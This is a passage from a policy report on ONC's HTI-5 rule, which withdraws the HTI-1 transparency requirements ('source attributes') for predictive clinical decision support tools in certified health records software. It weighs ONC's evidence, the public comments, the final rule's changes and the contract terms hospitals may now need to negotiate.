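None of these companies gives an industry-wide count of products certified by the deadline, products certified later, or products whose developers gave up decision support certification. The EHR Association's two articles predate the deadline. Anyone who wants these totals has to compile them from the CHPL, which lists each product's criteria separately.

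The total depends on whether one counts companies, modules or versions. Oracle, for example, lists 17 certified modules for its Cerner products. One of them reports antibiotic use to public health agencies, which has nothing to do with the DSI criterion, and the main clinical module appears twice, in a 2018 and a 2024 version. Lapses are even harder to count, because the old criterion expired for everyone and a developer that did not replace it could stay on the CHPL for its other functions.

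The CHPL also lists non-conformities, corrective action plans and direct reviews. The developers' summaries do not cover these, and the rule did not require companies to include findings against themselves, so a summary that mentions no violation is not evidence of a clean record. SLI Compliance's *ONC New* reports that, before the deadline, ONC asked certification bodies to check how products under the old criterion let users review source attributes for evidence-based tools. That check applied to products already under surveillance and came too early to cover the new predictive cards.

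A hospital that uses one of these products can learn little from the certificate beyond the developer's own attestation. The public summary adds commitments that customers can cite to the company. An Epic customer, for instance, can ask for the date of the last quarterly or half-yearly evaluation of its sepsis score. Neither document shows that the evaluation took place or that the score's card is complete and accurate.

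Someone has to open the card to find that out. They can check whether the required items are complete, search for published studies that the card omits, and compare the described training data with the hospital's own patients. Anyone with a web browser can start these checks for Note Assist, but a researcher examining the tools of Epic, Oracle Health or eClinicalWorks would generally need a hospital willing to share what its staff can see.

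## Whether the source attributes were used, and why the requirement was withdrawn

### What ONC knew about use

In the HTI-5 proposal, published on December 29, 2025, ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening, recording or modifying a source attribute. It also had no public evidence of benefits to patients, such as a hospital removing an untested algorithm or checking one against its own data. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to use a tool.

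ONC cited one source on clinicians' behaviour, an April 16, 2025 letter in which the EHR Association suggested certification requirements to cut. In it, developers reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. This is plausible, because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide whether to call a doctor, and a description of the training data won't settle that. But the letter came less than four months after the deadline, from companies that would be spared work if the requirement were cut, and ONC added no survey or count of its own.

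ONC had much better evidence on other functions. For the criterion on adding outside information to a patient's record, the proposal cites the results of developers' real world testing in 2024:

- Epic's customers reconciled 66 million medications, 40 million problems and 7 million allergies, having received 135 million care summaries.
- Oracle Health's clinicians added about 491,000 outside medications a month and rejected 2.69 million.
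- MEDITECH's Expanse product processed 17 million document exchanges, 99.67% of them successfully.

The Oracle Health figures are the most useful, because clinicians who reject more than five items for each one they accept are presumably reading them. ONC cited a lack of evidence, but it had done little to collect any. Developers could have counted card openings in a similar way and split the count by job, but HTI-1 did not require this. ONC also waived the 2026 plans for real world testing, which might have produced some figures.

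Public evidence was also unlikely to appear by itself. Most cards are visible only with a hospital login, and a committee that rejects a sepsis model after reading its card has little reason to announce the decision. When ONC published the proposal, most hospitals had had access to the cards for at most a year. A study of whether the cards changed hospitals' choices would have to follow several buying decisions before it could report results.

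Nearly every hospital uses certified software, so if clinicians had been enthusiastic about the cards, someone would probably have written about it. The absence of such reports is some evidence that they were not, but one year without them is a poor basis for concluding that the cards had no value.

ONC might have proposed removing the source attributes even if more people had used them. It also proposed removing the criterion on outside information, reasoning that clinicians used the function so widely that developers would keep it. Low use and wide use can both be valid reasons to remove a requirement, but accepting both puts a requirement at risk whether or not people use it.

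### Who was supposed to read the cards

ONC had expected the cards to help organizations as well as individual professionals such as bedside clinicians. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* describes them as an aid for organizations evaluating predictive tools.

Counting how often cards are opened can understate their effect. Suppose a hospital's AI committee reads the card for a sepsis score once, notices that the developer lists no outside validation, and insists on a local trial. That single reading could affect every adult the hospital admits, but it would add almost nothing to the count. A better measure would be the share of purchasing and deployment decisions in which someone consulted a card, and how many of those decisions changed as a result.

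The fact that clinicians did not use the cards in patient care still counts against the requirement, because ONC had urged them to ask for the cards. But it does not show that committees also ignored the cards, and the passage ONC cites from the Association's letter is about clinical users.

### The predicted savings

ONC expected transparency to help hospitals choose more accurate tools. In HTI-1, it estimated the benefits for two examples, sepsis detection and hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent. For sepsis, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years as hospitals adopted models that catch more cases.

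In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC wrote that it had found no published research or other evidence that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate and use AI. It understood that the predicted benefits "are not being realized."

The original estimate was optimistic. To save money this way, a hospital has to compare the cards, find a better model that works with its software, switch to it, and have staff who respond to the alerts in time. Even comparing the cards was difficult, because HTI-1 set no common performance measures. But a year without published results doesn't disprove a ten-year estimate. ONC had good grounds to doubt its figure but no data showing that hospitals had failed to choose better models.

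### Cost, competitors and executive orders

ONC also argued, as developers had told it, that the requirements were expensive and slowed innovation. But the proposal's one concrete example concerns another part of the criterion. Certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in the federal data standard, including a patient's phone number and the type of phone, which few models would need. ONC proposed to limit this to the data that rule-based alerts already had to support, plus clinical notes, assessments and treatment plans. That change is sensible, but it is unrelated to whether developers should describe how they tested a model.

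The complaint about competitors has more force. The EHR Association called it "simply unacceptable" that certified developers faced rigorous requirements while many other technology companies in the field did not. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat similar technologies alike. It had proposed a wider reach in April 2023 but dropped the idea after developers objected. Removing the requirement makes the treatment more equal, in the sense that a hospital comparing its EHR developer's sepsis score with an outside company's will have no federally required card for either.

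President Trump's executive orders gave ONC a reason for the withdrawal that was unrelated to whether the source attributes were used. HTI-1 had cited two orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on AI safety, and Trump revoked both on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he issued Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review what they had done under the AI safety order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the model cards more than six months before Biden's AI order, but it considered the aims of the cards and the order much the same.

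Executive Order 14192, issued on January 31, called for cuts in what companies spend to comply with federal rules. Both of Trump's orders came within five weeks of the DSI deadline, before ONC could have learned how the cards were working.

### The replies to the proposal

ONC accepted comments until February 27, 2026. A large majority opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic gives no figures for how often those teams used the cards.

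The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The comparison suggests a benefit that counting readers would not measure. A food company that has to print the sugar content may decide to use less sugar, and a developer that has to describe how it tested for bias may likewise decide to run a test. But the pressure on developers was weaker because most cards were visible only to a hospital's chosen users, whereas anyone in a shop can read a food label, including rivals and journalists.

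WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data exchange, also opposed changing the DSI requirements, according to TechTarget. It doubted that developers would keep functions once ONC stopped requiring them. It thought products might not change at first, but developers could drop older functions as they added new ones.

The cards are especially vulnerable to the problem WEDI warns about, because an empty field takes little work to keep but accurate contents need regular updates. A developer could retrain its models and leave the old descriptions on the screen for years. But WEDI's warning, like the nutrition label comparison, is an argument from principle, not a report of how the cards were used.

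### The final rule

ONC finalized the proposal on October 26, 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC's point about clinicians is narrower than the claim in its proposal and easier to defend, but with it ONC did not answer the commenters who had named other readers of the cards.

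ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum standard that still applies to them.

By contrast, ONC had proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an article for investors (Gayed, 2026). Providers had warned that without the criteria, they would have to check for themselves that the software still had these functions. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand features in a contract.

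The same argument applies to the cards. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, but they can't easily verify a sepsis model either. A rural hospital without data scientists would probably find it harder to investigate a model's training data than to check whether its software logs out idle users.

Gayed reports that ONC said it had seen no benefits from the cards that justified the cost, and that the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers. But a small group can still supply most hospitals, and ONC notes in its proposal that Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH together provide the majority of EHR systems in the United States.

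The DSI criterion remains in a reduced form. In the table, the changes to testing come from Gayed, and the removals come from Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*. ONC had not proposed to remove the two functions marked as remaining.

| Requirement | After HTI-5 takes effect |
|---|---|
| Store and show source attributes, and let users edit them | Removed |
| Manage the risks of predictive tools the developer supplies | Removed |
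| Keep the attributes and risk practices up to date | Removed |
| Let authorized users switch on rule-based and predictive tools | Remains |
| Collect and export feedback on rule-based alerts | Remains |
| Test usability | Developers attest instead of running formal laboratory tests |
| Test certified functions in actual use | No annual plans; developers report results only for certain API criteria |

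HTI-5 also removes requirements that predate HTI-1. It drops the source attributes for both evidence-based and predictive tools, and the older decision support criterion had already required such information for rule-based alerts. A certified product will no longer have to show which guideline or study an alert comes from.

ONC set the effective date at 60 days after publication in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. The sixtieth day is Sunday, December 27, but GAO gives the date as Monday, December 28. A few amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, but Nonalgorithmic says the requirements for both the cards and risk management end on December 28. Developers still have to comply with them until then.

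Pennic reports savings of $1.55 billion in present value for the whole rule, or $108.1 million a year, with no separate figure for the cards. The old sepsis estimate averages up to $300 million a year. If even 40% of that benefit had been achieved, it would have exceeded the savings from the entire rule. The comparison is rough because the two figures were calculated differently, but ONC's case clearly depends on its judgement that the cards were achieving very little.

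The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Its statement does not mention the cards.

### What hospitals will have to secure by contract

From December 28, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. A hospital could also ask for things that HTI-1 left out or made optional:

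- results from outside validation, or a written statement that the developer looked for studies and found none
- the share of true cases the model misses, overall and by demographic group, so that the hospital can compare products
- the version of the model and the date of its last update
- notice before the developer retrains or replaces the model
- prompt warning of serious faults found at other hospitals
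- a schedule for checking the model's performance, with the right to see the results

The schedule matters because federal certification will not require the developer to keep monitoring a predictive tool after a hospital starts using it. The hospital will have to monitor the tool itself or pay someone else to. Nonalgorithmic also recommends recording the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes.

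Nonalgorithmic cites WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in six states, as an example of what such records can reveal. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised this to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The vendors may have meant the AI to pass doubtful cases to people, so the gap isn't an error rate. But without the records, nobody outside the program would have known about it.

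Large health systems can probably negotiate terms like these. A small hospital that buys a standard package has much less bargaining power and may need to join other buyers. Hospitals that already have the cards can easily save copies now, before an upgrade removes them, so that they have a dated description of each tool to compare with its later performance.
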